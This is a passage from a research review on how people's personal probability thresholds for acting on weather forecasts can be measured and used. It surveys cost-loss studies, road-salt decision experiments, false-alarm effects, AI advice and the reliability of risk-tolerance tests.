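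People also applied their own thresholds to forecasts without probabilities. When the forecast gave only a low of 33°F, one degree above the temperature that would damage the fruit, 72% of the growers paid for protection. About as many, 75%, paid when the forecast gave a 40% chance of frost. So people allowed for error even without a probability, but each had to guess how large the error might be.

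### Why doubling the cost changed so little

Morss and colleagues expected more people to pay $10,000 than $20,000, but the two groups gave similar answers. Their article, *Examining the use of weather forecasts in decision scenarios* (2010), concludes that most respondents did not follow the simplest cost-loss model.

The survey was an imperfect test of that model. Under the average-expense rule, the two groups should make opposite choices only when the chance of damage is between 10% and 20%, and none of the forecasts fell inside that range. At exactly 10% or 20%, one group should have been indifferent. So people who followed the rule perfectly could have given the same answers at both prices.

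But the respondents' actual thresholds covered a much wider range, and doubling the price should have raised nearly all of them. If every threshold had doubled, the share of people willing to pay the higher price at a 40% probability would have matched the share willing to pay the lower price at 20%. In the combined sample, 26% of people were consistently willing to pay once the probability reached 20%, and 62% once it reached 40%, which suggests roughly how large the difference should have been. With about 300 people in each version of each scenario, Morss and colleagues would almost certainly have detected it.

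Perhaps some people do have a fixed probability at which they start to worry, whatever protection costs. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* describes this habit, in which people treat a risk as too unlikely to matter and then neglect its consequences. Researchers have often observed it with natural disasters, but it mainly concerns probabilities far below 40%.

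Morss and colleagues offer two other explanations. Each respondent saw only one price, so nothing drew attention to whether it was high or low. And nobody gained or lost real money, so respondents had little reason to work out whether protection was worth its price.

A German survey suggests that people do respond to the stakes when they can compare them. *Perception and Use of Uncertainty in Severe Weather Warnings* (Kox, 2018) describes a 2014 study in which 1,342 Berlin residents imagined owning a garden centre with plants outside. Each resident answered four versions of the question, either typing in the chance of frost at which they would move the plants indoors or saying they would leave them out.

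| Frost and plants | Average threshold of those who would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Slight frost, ordinary plants | 46.4% | 22.8% |
| Slight frost, valuable plants | 39.9% | 23.1% |
| Severe frost, ordinary plants | 38.8% | 11.9% |
| Severe frost, valuable plants | 35.7% | 12.6% |

The thresholds moved in the right direction, but only from 46.4% to 39.9%. Under the cost-loss rule, that fall would correspond to plants worth only about 16% more, a small increase for plants described as being of great value. Describing the plants as valuable also did not reduce the share of people who would leave them outside.

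The Berlin study provides only limited evidence about why the Americans ignored the price, because it varied the loss and not the cost, and described the loss in words instead of money. Everyone also saw the four versions in the same order, so some people may have lowered their answers because the change in wording hinted that they should. Still, the results make it unlikely that most people are indifferent to the stakes. Inattention and seeing only one price are both more plausible explanations for the American result, but these surveys can't separate them. Showing each person both prices in random order, with and without real payments, would help separate them. For now, an assistant can't assume that someone who asks for a warning at 40% has taken the price of the precaution into account.

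### The reasons behind a threshold

*Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, by Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, is a much smaller study that recorded people's reasons as well as the probabilities at which they would act. The participants were 74 people at a public event at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They considered a trip to the beach in five days' time, when the weather might be warm and dry. They also imagined being at a campsite the day before possible dangerous winds, with sustained speeds above 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h). The researchers encouraged them to picture who would be with them and how far they would be from home.

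Most participants said they would go to the beach if the chance of good weather was above about 70%. They would generally leave a campsite at a lower probability of dangerous wind. Rodwell and colleagues concluded that a weather presenter should certainly warn viewers when the probability of dangerous wind is 30%.

Under the formula based on the costs of mistakes, a beach threshold of 70% means that a wasted trip is about 2.3 times as bad as missing a good day. One participant with that threshold said "I hate sitting on the beach in the rain" and added that taking three children was quite an expedition. Another, who would go at any probability, said "I love being on beaches, whatever the weather". A wet day at the beach is not a loss for this person, so a forecast has no loss to prevent.

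At the campsite, a parent who didn't want to spoil the family's fun or expose young children to flying branches chose 50%. Taken literally, that means the parent considers leaving unnecessarily as bad as staying through dangerous winds. Another participant would stay until the chance reached 70%, "making it an adventure with the family" as they held the tent down together, but also said that they didn't really go camping. Rodwell and colleagues suspect that a lack of first-hand experience may make people bolder. If so, the 70% partly reflects a mistaken idea of what the wind would do, and a description of the danger might change it. But the 70% is a preference if the person knows what such winds are like and enjoys them.

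One participant, who never went camping, asked how to vote. *User decisions* (2020) describes a second event, which Rodwell and colleagues held at an online workshop in November 2020 to avoid this problem. This time, 27 people each chose a situation of their own that the same wind would affect. The organisers slowly lowered the chance from 100%, and people raised a hand when they would change their decision. The thresholds they reported afterwards ranged from 10% to 50%.

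| Decision | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pack a windproof jacket | 10% | It is easy to pack |
| Secure a sun canopy at a wedding | 10% | The possible loss is large |
| Skip cycling to work | 30% | The person can take the train |
| Skip renting a beach umbrella | 40% | A closed umbrella wastes the rent, but going without risks sunburn |
| Prepare a traditional windmill for strong wind | 50% | The sails may break, but stopping means grinding flour with electricity |

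The jacket has a 10% threshold because the precaution takes almost no effort, and the canopy has the same threshold because the possible loss is large.

The Harris Poll UK's *The Forecast Effect* describes a more recent poll of 1,000 British adults that also asked about outings. At a 20% chance of rain, 19% said they would change their plans to visit an outdoor attraction, compared with 55% at a 40% chance and about 70% at a 50% chance. A press release about the same poll, *Brits are ditching plans at the last minute*, adds that 82% would change their plans at 60% and 93% at 80%. So the typical person would change plans at a chance of rain somewhat below 40%, which is roughly consistent with wanting a 70% chance of good weather for the beach.

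The percentages alone don't justify the Harris Poll UK's description of these reactions as pessimistic. If a wet visit is twice as bad as missing a dry one, a person should cancel once the chance of rain passes one in three. Similarly, 60% of those polled said they had cancelled plans because of a forecast and then seen better weather than expected, but people who sensibly cancel at a 40% chance of rain will have that experience more often than not.

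### Scoring forecasts by what users need

Rodwell and colleagues used their participants' thresholds to build a new measure of forecast quality, the User Brier Score. The ordinary Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. The User Brier Score uses the thresholds that participants gave instead of weighting all possible thresholds equally, as the ordinary score does.

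The calculation sets every user's loss at 1, so a user who acts pays C/L and a user who fails to act before the event pays 1. It averages these expenses over all the users and all the forecasts, and then compares the result with two extremes:

User Brier Score = (expense with the forecast − expense with a perfect forecast) ÷ (expense with the worst forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

The worst forecast is one that always confidently predicts the opposite of what happens. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

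Suppose the only users are the host, with a threshold of 15%, and the neighbour, with a threshold of 30%. On a dry day, lowering the forecast from 80% to 50% improves the ordinary Brier score from 0.64 to 0.25 but doesn't change the User Brier Score, because both people hire a tent either way. On a stormy day, raising the forecast from 10% to 35% leads both to hire a tent and removes all their avoidable expense.

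Rodwell and colleagues applied both scores to ECMWF forecasts from 1995 to 2018. The User Brier Score was higher, meaning worse, for both the beach and the campsite, largely because few participants had high thresholds. A major problem was "complete misses", in which the event happened although none of the ensemble's model runs showed it. In these cases the forecast probability was 0%, so even the most cautious camper had no reason to leave. The full paper, *User decisions, and how these could guide developments in probabilistic forecasting* (2020), reports that the frequency of complete misses halved over the period.

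The score has two weaknesses as a measure of how much forecasts help people. It sets everyone's loss at 1, so a spoiled picnic counts as much as a serious injury if the thresholds are the same. It also assumes that people's stated thresholds match their real costs and losses, including emotional ones, so the adventurous camper's 70% counts as a genuine preference even if it comes from inexperience.

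Developers of AI weather models also have to choose whose thresholds to use. *GenCast* (2023), which describes one such model, notes that a standard score gives a lot of weight to thresholds that hardly matter in practice. For severe weather, the paper concentrates on cost-loss ratios of about 1% to 20%. Many people in the surveys name much higher thresholds. Kox reports that in an earlier study, fewer than 10% of the German emergency workers would start preparing for a violent storm at a probability of 40% or lower. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) says that earlier studies of forecast value used simple cost-loss decisions, and its own tests cover decisions in agriculture, civil protection and renewable energy.

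### How far to trust the answers

A stated threshold can also reflect what someone thinks of forecasters. In Berlin, people who believed that meteorologists use probabilities to hide their ignorance named higher thresholds in all four versions of the question. So did people who wanted experts to give definite answers. Suppose someone would act at a real 20% chance but thinks forecasters double every risk. This person will ask for a warning at 40%, and an assistant that applies the 40% to a well-calibrated forecast will warn them too late.

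In the Berlin results, people with more direct experience of severe weather named higher thresholds for severe frost, which also complicates the idea that inexperience makes people bold. Kox suggests that they may have already taken precautions or felt better able to cope. However, the questions about experience concerned events such as thunderstorms and violent gusts, so they may be a poor measure of what a person knows about frost.

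The thresholds people give also depend on how they are asked. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a 2023 study, compared two methods. In one, people responded to short descriptions of patients. In the other, a group weighed the harms of acting and not acting. The patient descriptions gave systematically lower thresholds. Neither method is clearly the right one. People reading about patients may repeat the guidelines they already know, while some participants in the group discussions argued about how terrible a death would be and ignored how unlikely it was.

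People may also not do what they say they would. *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020) tested weather warnings in Switzerland that described likely damage as well as the weather. In an online survey about an imagined situation, these warnings made people more likely to say they would protect themselves. In a field experiment with real wind warnings on a smartphone app, describing the damage had no effect, although people responded more to stronger winds and to warnings that came closer to the event.

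This looks like a failure of hypothetical questions, but a more direct comparison is less clear. *Do intentions indicate actual behaviour?* (2020) compared the field results with those from an imagined version of almost identical design. The effect of the warning type did not differ significantly between the two, and the researchers concluded that imagined situations are good enough for comparing types of warning. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two effects are equal. Even if they are, this supports using surveys to learn which of two messages works better, but not to predict whether someone who says they would act at 30% will do so. Choices with money at stake come closer to testing that.

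## Experiments: what people do with forecasts, warnings and advice

In the summer of 2004, 51 students at Pennsylvania State University each ran an imaginary company that salts a town's roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night, and the company paid a penalty if it didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing. The students later exchanged their tokens for dollars. Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) used this game in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* to test whether non-specialists make better decisions when they know how uncertain a forecast is. Other researchers have since adapted the game to test warnings and advice.

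### Adding uncertainty to a temperature forecast

Each student played three games of 30 nights. Each night, the student saw a forecast of the overnight low, decided whether to salt and then learned the actual temperature. The penalty ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays, so the cost-loss ratio varied between 50% and 10%. Someone who always salted at the same forecast temperature would be too cautious on some nights and too bold on others.

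One group of 17 saw only the forecast temperature and knew that forecasts were typically wrong by about 2°F. A second group of 19 also saw the typical error for that night. The remaining 15 saw the forecast temperature, the typical error for that night and the probability of freezing.

Roulston and colleagues compared expected profits, calculated from the true probabilities to remove the effect of luck. These averaged 14,180 tokens per game when students saw only the temperature, 15,590 when they also saw the nightly error, and 15,840 when they saw the probability as well. The extra information was worth about $1.40 to $1.70 per game, and students who had it took roughly 30% less risk, measured by the variance of their profits. Actual profits were almost identical in the three groups because luck masked the difference.

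Stating the probability as well as the nightly error gave no significant extra benefit, but the groups were small and no group saw the probability without the error. The advantage of uncertainty information also shrank after the first game, partly because the later games had fewer close decisions. A crude rule of salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing differed from the best rule on six nights in the first game, but on only two and three nights in the later games.

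### A probability or a recommendation?

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes three experiments with a simpler version, the road-salt task. Students first see a forecast, such as a low of 35°F, and rate how much they trust it. They then either pay $1,000 to salt the roads or pay nothing and risk a $6,000 penalty. Finally, they guess the overnight low and see the real one. The cost-loss ratio is one in six, so salting whenever the chance of freezing is 17% or higher costs the least on average.

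In the first experiment, 304 students played for 120 nights. Some saw only the temperature, while others also saw a probability ("20% chance"), a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") or a recommendation from a computerised aid. The aid recommended salting when the probability was 17% or above. Students knew that its recommendations were based on the uncertainty and the costs, but they didn't know the threshold.

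The forecasts were calibrated, but on half the nights their errors were twice as large. On those nights the chance of freezing was always at least 26%, so the best policy was to salt every time. The table covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first, and shows how much more each group spent per night, on average, than someone following the best rule.

| Forecast | Extra cost, ordinary errors | Extra cost, doubled errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
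|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| With recommendation | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| With probability | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| With frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Across both kinds of night, students who were given a probability did better than those given only the temperature, by about 0.76 standard deviations. The recommendation improved decisions by about 0.25 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Among the other 134 students, who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference.

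Students with the aid could have matched the best rule by always following the aid's advice, but on average they stopped after three nights. On the 60 nights with ordinary errors, the aid recommended salting 42 times, and 25 of those 42 nights stayed above freezing. The advice probably seemed like a waste of money to someone who didn't know the threshold.

In the second experiment, which had 164 students after exclusions, explaining the advice did not significantly reduce costs. Some students read how the aid calculated its threshold, and others read why unnecessary salting pays off in the long run. The recommendation did reduce wrong decisions when the chance of freezing was close to 17%, from 41% of such nights to 35%, but mistakes so close to the threshold cost little.

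In the third experiment, students who saw both the recommendation and a probability spent an average of $1,034 per night, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature, a difference of almost one standard deviation. But no group saw the probability alone, so the experiment could not show whether the recommendation had contributed. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) reported that the recommendation had not improved on the probability. The research later appeared in a psychology journal as *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012).

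### Comparing all four formats

In *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, Grounds (2016) repeated the task in three experiments, with 60 nights per person. In the first, 261 online workers received a flat $1, and the format had no significant effect on their costs. The next two experiments paid bonuses for good results and compared all four formats directly. The table gives the average expected cost per night.

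| Forecast | 339 students | 695 online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,100 | $1,053 |
| With recommendation | $1,096 | $1,032 |
| With probability | $1,051 | $1,020 |
| With both | $1,021 | $1,012 |

Combining the probability with a recommendation led to the lowest cost in both experiments. Compared with the temperature alone, the combination improved decisions by 1.05 standard deviations among students and 0.55 among online workers. Most of this improvement came from the probability. Adding the recommendation saved students another $30 and online workers another $8, but Grounds does not report either saving as significant. For the online workers, the recommendation alone saved nearly two-thirds as much as the probability did, although this saving was not significant either. Showing both is therefore reasonable, but the evidence that a recommendation adds anything to a probability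 is weak.

Every group also spent more than $1,000 per night, the cost of always salting, so the average participant would have saved money by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. Using the forecasts perfectly would have saved only $76 per night compared with always salting, because most nights were risky enough to justify salting.

The bonuses may have encouraged people to gamble. Bonuses started at the balance that someone who salted every night would finish with, so the safe policy earned no bonus, and someone who had fallen below that balance had no bonus to lose. LeClerc attributes the students' risk-taking partly to the way people choose between losses, but the payment scheme could account for some of it.

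Seeing a probability can also make people too relaxed about small risks. In the first of LeClerc's experiments, students who saw probabilities failed to salt on 65% of nights when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, compared with 51% for students who saw only the temperature. Twenty students in the probability group said they used a probability threshold, on average 31%. Of the 155 students who saw a probability or frequency, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salting with the penalty. Such people can learn from a recommendation that 20% is high enough to justify acting. Grounds found that adding a recommendation to the probability reduced this kind of mistake in both of the experiments with bonuses.

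### Do numbers harm anyone?

Forecasters sometimes leave out probabilities because they worry about confusing people less comfortable with numbers. To test this, Grounds gave participants seven questions about probability and statistics. People with higher scores generally made better decisions, often even when they saw no probability. Among online workers who could earn a bonus, scores explained 6% of the variation in costs for those who saw a probability and 4% for those who saw only a temperature. Numeracy may therefore help people weigh the cost against the penalty as well as understand percentages.

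The least numerate quarter of participants, who answered at most two questions correctly, did not do significantly worse with any format in any of the three experiments. In the largest, they spent an average of $1,035 per night with a probability and $1,070 with only a temperature, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Younger people and people with higher incomes did not do worse with a probability either.

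People with no more than a high school diploma benefited from any addition to the temperature. They spent $1,115 with the temperature alone, $1,034 with a probability, $1,019 with a recommendation and $1,030 with both. This group had only 59 people across the four formats, too few to show which addition is best. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) also found that the benefit of forecasts that give a range of temperatures did not depend on education.

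No group did significantly worse with numbers, but the samples may have missed some of the people most likely to struggle. Grounds excluded 106 online workers from the largest experiment because they made too many errors judging whether sentences made sense, and only 4% of participants were 60 or older. Other ways of showing uncertainty may also cause problems. *Communication of uncertainty in temperature forecasts* tested tables and bar graphs on undergraduates and found that they improved choices on average but made them worse in some cases.

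### False alarms

Students may have ignored the aid because of false alarms, so LeClerc varied how often these occurred. In this experiment, 388 students played for 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. The penalty was $5,000, so it was best to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The aid's threshold was 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the students with the aid also saw the probability of freezing. A separate group saw only the temperature.

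A higher threshold reduced false alarms but left more freezes without a warning. The table combines students who saw the probability with those who did not. Compliance is how often students' decisions matched the aid's advice, relative to how often the decisions of students without the aid would have matched it. A value of 1.00 means the advice had no effect.

| Aid's threshold | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Expected cost |
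|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 of 18 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 of 18 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 of 18 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 of 18 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

Trust was 0.43 points lower with the most false alarms than with the fewest. Students trusted the 40% aid most, but its advice had no overall effect on what they did, perhaps because it missed so many freezes. Asking users how much they trust a warning is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will act on it.

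Without a probability, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or costs. Keeping the threshold at 20% and showing the probability worked much better, raising compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and reducing the expected cost from $1,050 to $991, an improvement of about 0.9 standard deviations. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but not significantly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, also concluded that showing the probability worked better than raising the threshold.

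These results give little support to the idea in Roulston and Smith's compliance model that forecasters should warn less often to keep people's attention. But the test was limited, because the false alarm rate varied only from 53% to 68%. Warnings of rare disasters can have far higher false alarm rates, and people may respond differently to them.

Students also mixed the advice with their own judgement. Obeying the 20% aid would have cost $920 per night, and obeying the 40% aid about $1,138. Students who saw only the aid's advice and the temperature spent $1,050 with the 20% aid, which was more than if they had obeyed it, and $1,042 with the 40% aid, which was less. If people treat an assistant the same way, a well-chosen threshold will help them less than the theory predicts, and a badly chosen one will do less harm.

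### Confidence and advice from AI

In most recent experiments on AI advice, people judge facts instead of deciding whether to pay for a precaution. Showing them probabilities has had mixed results. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave logic puzzles to 184 people and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by about 20%. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted without improving their decisions. The AI was least confident about cases that people also found difficult, so its low scores did not help them find the right answer. In another experiment, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers overall but did not help them tell which answers were right.

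A probability is more useful in the road-salt task because the students had little other information about the chance of freezing. They could also pay $1,000 to protect themselves whatever the temperature turned out to be, so they didn't need to find an alternative answer.

People may also give AI predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment did this mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. In a 2025 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and otherwise to show people its prediction. This policy suits fact-checking but not choosing precautions, because the right precaution also depends on the person's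 costs and losses.

A conversational assistant may be more persuasive than LeClerc's aid, which gave one line of advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot strongly influenced which of two funds people chose, even when it promoted the worse one. The road-salt results therefore don't show that people would ignore a recommendation from a modern assistant.

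Researchers have yet to directly compare some of the most relevant kinds of AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people respond when an AI says that someone in a photograph is more likely to be over or under 21. It suggests that people may not treat such advice as evidence whose strength they know. It proposes future experiments that compare this wording with explicit recommendations and calibrated probabilities, and that vary the probability at which the AI makes a recommendation.

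### Would personal thresholds work better?

LeClerc and Grounds gave everyone in an experiment the same cost and penalty, and judged their decisions by average expense. By that measure, a cautious student who salted at a 12% chance of freezing made an error, even if the extra cost was worth it to them. These experiments show how people use advice based on a threshold the researchers chose, but not whether people would make better decisions with advice based on their own thresholds.

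LeClerc suggests that students may have ignored the aid because its threshold did not match their tolerance for risk. The false-alarm experiment provides weak evidence against this. Students in the earlier experiment who described a probability threshold put it at 31% on average, so advice at 30% should have suited more people than advice at 20%. But in the false-alarm experiment, when the advice came without a probability, compliance was 1.10 at 30% and 1.11 at 20%. The evidence is weak because the 31% came from 20 students who faced a different penalty, and their individual thresholds varied.

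Personalising the advice with a questionnaire may also be difficult. In the student experiment, Grounds asked people how likely they were to take various financial risks, and their answers did not predict their salting decisions, whichever format they saw. An assistant that relied on those answers might have chosen thresholds no closer to what the students wanted.

A direct test would first measure each person's threshold through repeated decisions with real money, preferably on two different days to check that it was stable. The researchers would then show everyone the same calibrated probabilities and randomly assign them to one of four groups:

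- Advice based on their own threshold.
- Advice based on the threshold that minimises average expense.
- Advice based on another participant's threshold.
- No advice.

The third group is needed because personal thresholds may be higher or lower than the average-expense threshold, which changes how often people are advised to act. Using another participant's threshold keeps the overall frequency of this advice about the same. If people did better with their own thresholds than with someone else's, the match between threshold and person would be the likely reason.

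The researchers would also need a fair measure of success. They could let participants try two kinds of advice without knowing which was personalised, and then pay to keep one. This would be better than measuring average expense, which would count against people who willingly pay extra for safety. It would also be better than measuring agreement with the thresholds recorded at the start, which would automatically favour personalised advice if people followed it. The researchers could also compare participants' decisions with those they made on another day, when they had plenty of time and a full explanation of the consequences.

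It would also help to separate caution from skill at recognising dangerous nights. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on different ways of presenting AI advice, uses a standard measure of how readily people say yes:

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

In the road-salt task, H would be the share of freezing nights on which a person salts, and F the share of non-freezing nights on which they salt. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A lower c means the person salts more readily. A separate measure shows how well they distinguish the two kinds of night. Good personal advice should move c closer to the level that suits the person without making them worse at telling the nights apart.

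Such an experiment might need many participants. With a $6,000 loss and forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a threshold that is 10 percentage points wrong costs $30 per forecast on average, and one that is 5 points wrong costs $7.50. In Grounds's experiments, the standard deviation of participants' average costs was typically about $70. With that much variation, a study would need about 85 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a $30 difference, and almost 1,400 per group for a $7.50 difference. It would need even more people if they followed only some of the advice, as participants did in the road-salt task.

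## Measurement studies: how reliably risk tolerance can be elicited

An assistant could try to measure a person's risk attitude once and use the score for every later decision. Financial companies already ask clients how much risk they are willing to take. Researchers have developed many tests, some based on choices between gambles and others on self-descriptions. But the same person often looks cautious on one test and bold on another.

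### From a switching point to a number

In each row of a multiple price list, a person chooses between a safer and a riskier gamble. For *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people, mostly students, a list with ten rows. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher prize rose by 10 percentage points per row, from 10% in the first to 100% in the last.

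Someone who cares only about the average takes A four times and then switches to B, because in row 5 A is worth $1.80 on average and B about $1.98. A more cautious person switches later. To turn the switching point into a number, Holt and Laury assume that x dollars have a utility of

u(x) = x^(1−r) ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the person's risk aversion. An r of 0 means caring only about the average, and an r of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility. Suppose someone takes A six times, so they prefer A at a 60% chance and B at a 70% chance. They would be indifferent in row 6 if

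0.6 × u(2.00) + 0.4 × u(1.60) = 0.6 × u(3.85) + 0.4 × u(0.10)

which holds when r is about 0.41. The same equation with 0.7 and 0.3 holds when r is about 0.68, so this person's r is between 0.41 and 0.68.

The table's last column converts r into a threshold for a host with $3,000 who can pay $300 to avoid a $2,000 loss. The conversion assumes that r applies to all of the host's money, but Holt and Laury calculated it from the prizes alone.

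| Safe choices | r | Share of people, top prize $3.85 | Share of people, top prize $77 | Host's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 6% | above 16% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% | 14–16% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% | 13–14% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% | 11–13% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% | 10–11% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% | 8–10% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% | below 8% |

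The thresholds are less certain than they look, because the formula treats all caution as a result of the shape of the utility curve. Someone who values every dollar equally but squares the probability of a better outcome, as in Buchak's main example, would also make six safe choices. That person would hire the tent at 7.8% rather than at the 11–13% in the table.

The result also depends on the size of the prizes and on whether they are real. With real money, people made an average of 5.2 safe choices when the prizes were a few dollars, 6.0 when they were 20 times as large and 7.2 at 90 times, although only 18 people faced the largest prizes. With imaginary prizes, the average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3. Of the 93 people who answered both versions at 20 times the original prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less so. An assistant that asks about imaginary gambles will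 therefore tend to underestimate how cautious people are when a lot is at stake.

### Other ways to ask

Some researchers show people separate pairs of gambles, often chosen at random, because each choice is easier to understand than a whole list. One pair might offer $40 for certain or a coin flip between $20 and $80. The flip pays $50 on average, but it either halves or doubles the $40, so a person with an r of 1 is indifferent. Taking the $40 suggests an r above 1, and taking the flip suggests one below 1.

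Each choice gives only one limit on r, and people sometimes contradict themselves, so researchers need a statistical model of errors to combine the answers. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) describes a flaw in common models of this kind. If two people's choices are equally noisy, the models often predict that the more risk-averse person will take the riskier option more often. In the $40 example, the difference in utility between the two options is over 50 times smaller for someone with an r of 3 than for someone with an r of 1.5. The same amount of noise therefore makes the more cautious person's predicted choices almost random.

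A quicker method is to ask for a single choice from an ordered set of gambles. In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) offered students six options, from a certain €9 to a coin flip for €24 or nothing. The third option was a flip for €6 or €15. Someone who prefers it to both the second (€7.50 or €12) and the fourth (€4.50 or €18) has an r between about 0.6 and 1.

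Self-report scales ask people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, without using gambles. A general question asks for one overall rating, and domain-specific questions ask for separate ratings for money, health, driving and so on. A person might answer 3 for money and 7 for sport. No formula converts a rating of 3 into a threshold, so an assistant would need data on how people with that rating behave.

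In medicine, the standard gamble measures how bad a health condition is for a patient. The patient imagines choosing between living with the condition and taking a treatment that either cures them or kills them at once. An interviewer varies the chance of a cure until the patient finds the two options equally good. If that chance is 90%, the condition has a utility of 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

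This number mixes the patient's dislike of the condition with their attitude to risk. If the patient squares the probability of a better outcome, the utility is really 0.81. The mixture doesn't matter for a decision about that treatment, because the answer already gives the highest risk of death the patient would accept, which is 10%. That limit may not reveal much about their attitude to financial risk. *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* cites four studies that varied the type of reward, such as money or health, all of which found that risk attitudes were not always constant.

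### Do different tests agree?

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in a day-long session. The measures included questions about attitudes, tasks such as lotteries, and questions about risky habits such as smoking. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

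| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes with other attitudes | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Habits with other habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tasks with other tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes with tasks | 0.06 | about 0.1 or less |

These averages are all low for tests meant to measure the same thing. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum acceptable correlation.

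The tasks in Holzmeister and Stefan's experiment agreed somewhat better. Their 198 students each completed four tasks, and the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. But at a correlation of 0.3, knowing a person's result on one task reduces the typical error in predicting their result on another by only about 5%. On average, a student's ranges of r overlapped for 2.8 of the 6 pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 for random answers. Holzmeister and Stefan also describe a 2017 study by Pedroni and colleagues, in which results varied substantially across six tasks even after allowing for measurement error and people's skill with numbers.

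For the group as a whole, r was 0.39 when people chose from the ordered set of gambles and 0.84 when they compared one gamble with a range of certain amounts. For the host with $3,000, these values give thresholds of 13% and 10%. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, using the wrong threshold of the two is as bad as losing less than $1 per forecast. For a host with only $2,100, the thresholds are 11% and 6%, and using the wrong one is as bad as losing $3 to $5 per forecast.

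### Do people give the same answers later?

Six months after the first session, 109 of Frey and colleagues' participants took the tests again. The correlation between their first and second results averaged 0.68 for attitudes, 0.65 for habits and 0.46 for tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for attitudes, 0.60 for habits and 0.25 for tasks. Insurance tasks, which most resemble paying for a precaution, had the lowest reliability of any type of task, at 0.21.

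*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined a US household survey question that offers four levels of willingness to take financial risks. In the 3,712 households where the same person answered in 2007 and 2009, the correlation between the two answers was 0.47, and 41% chose a different level the second time. The financial crisis may have changed some people's attitudes, but the average answer barely moved. In a separate sample of 171 people tested six months apart, with no crisis in between, the correlation was 0.57, and 36% moved by at least two points on a 0–10 scale.

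These changes can greatly affect AI advice. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven language models the details of 800 households, first with the 2007 answer and then with the 2009 answer. For households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of savings to hold in stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

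Averaging answers to several questions should improve reliability if the questions measure the same attitude. Under a standard formula, averaging three questions that each have a reliability of 0.47 gives a combined reliability of 0.73. But when Bakshi and colleagues added three questions about specific investments, most models' advice became more cautious but not detectably steadier relative to the differences between people.

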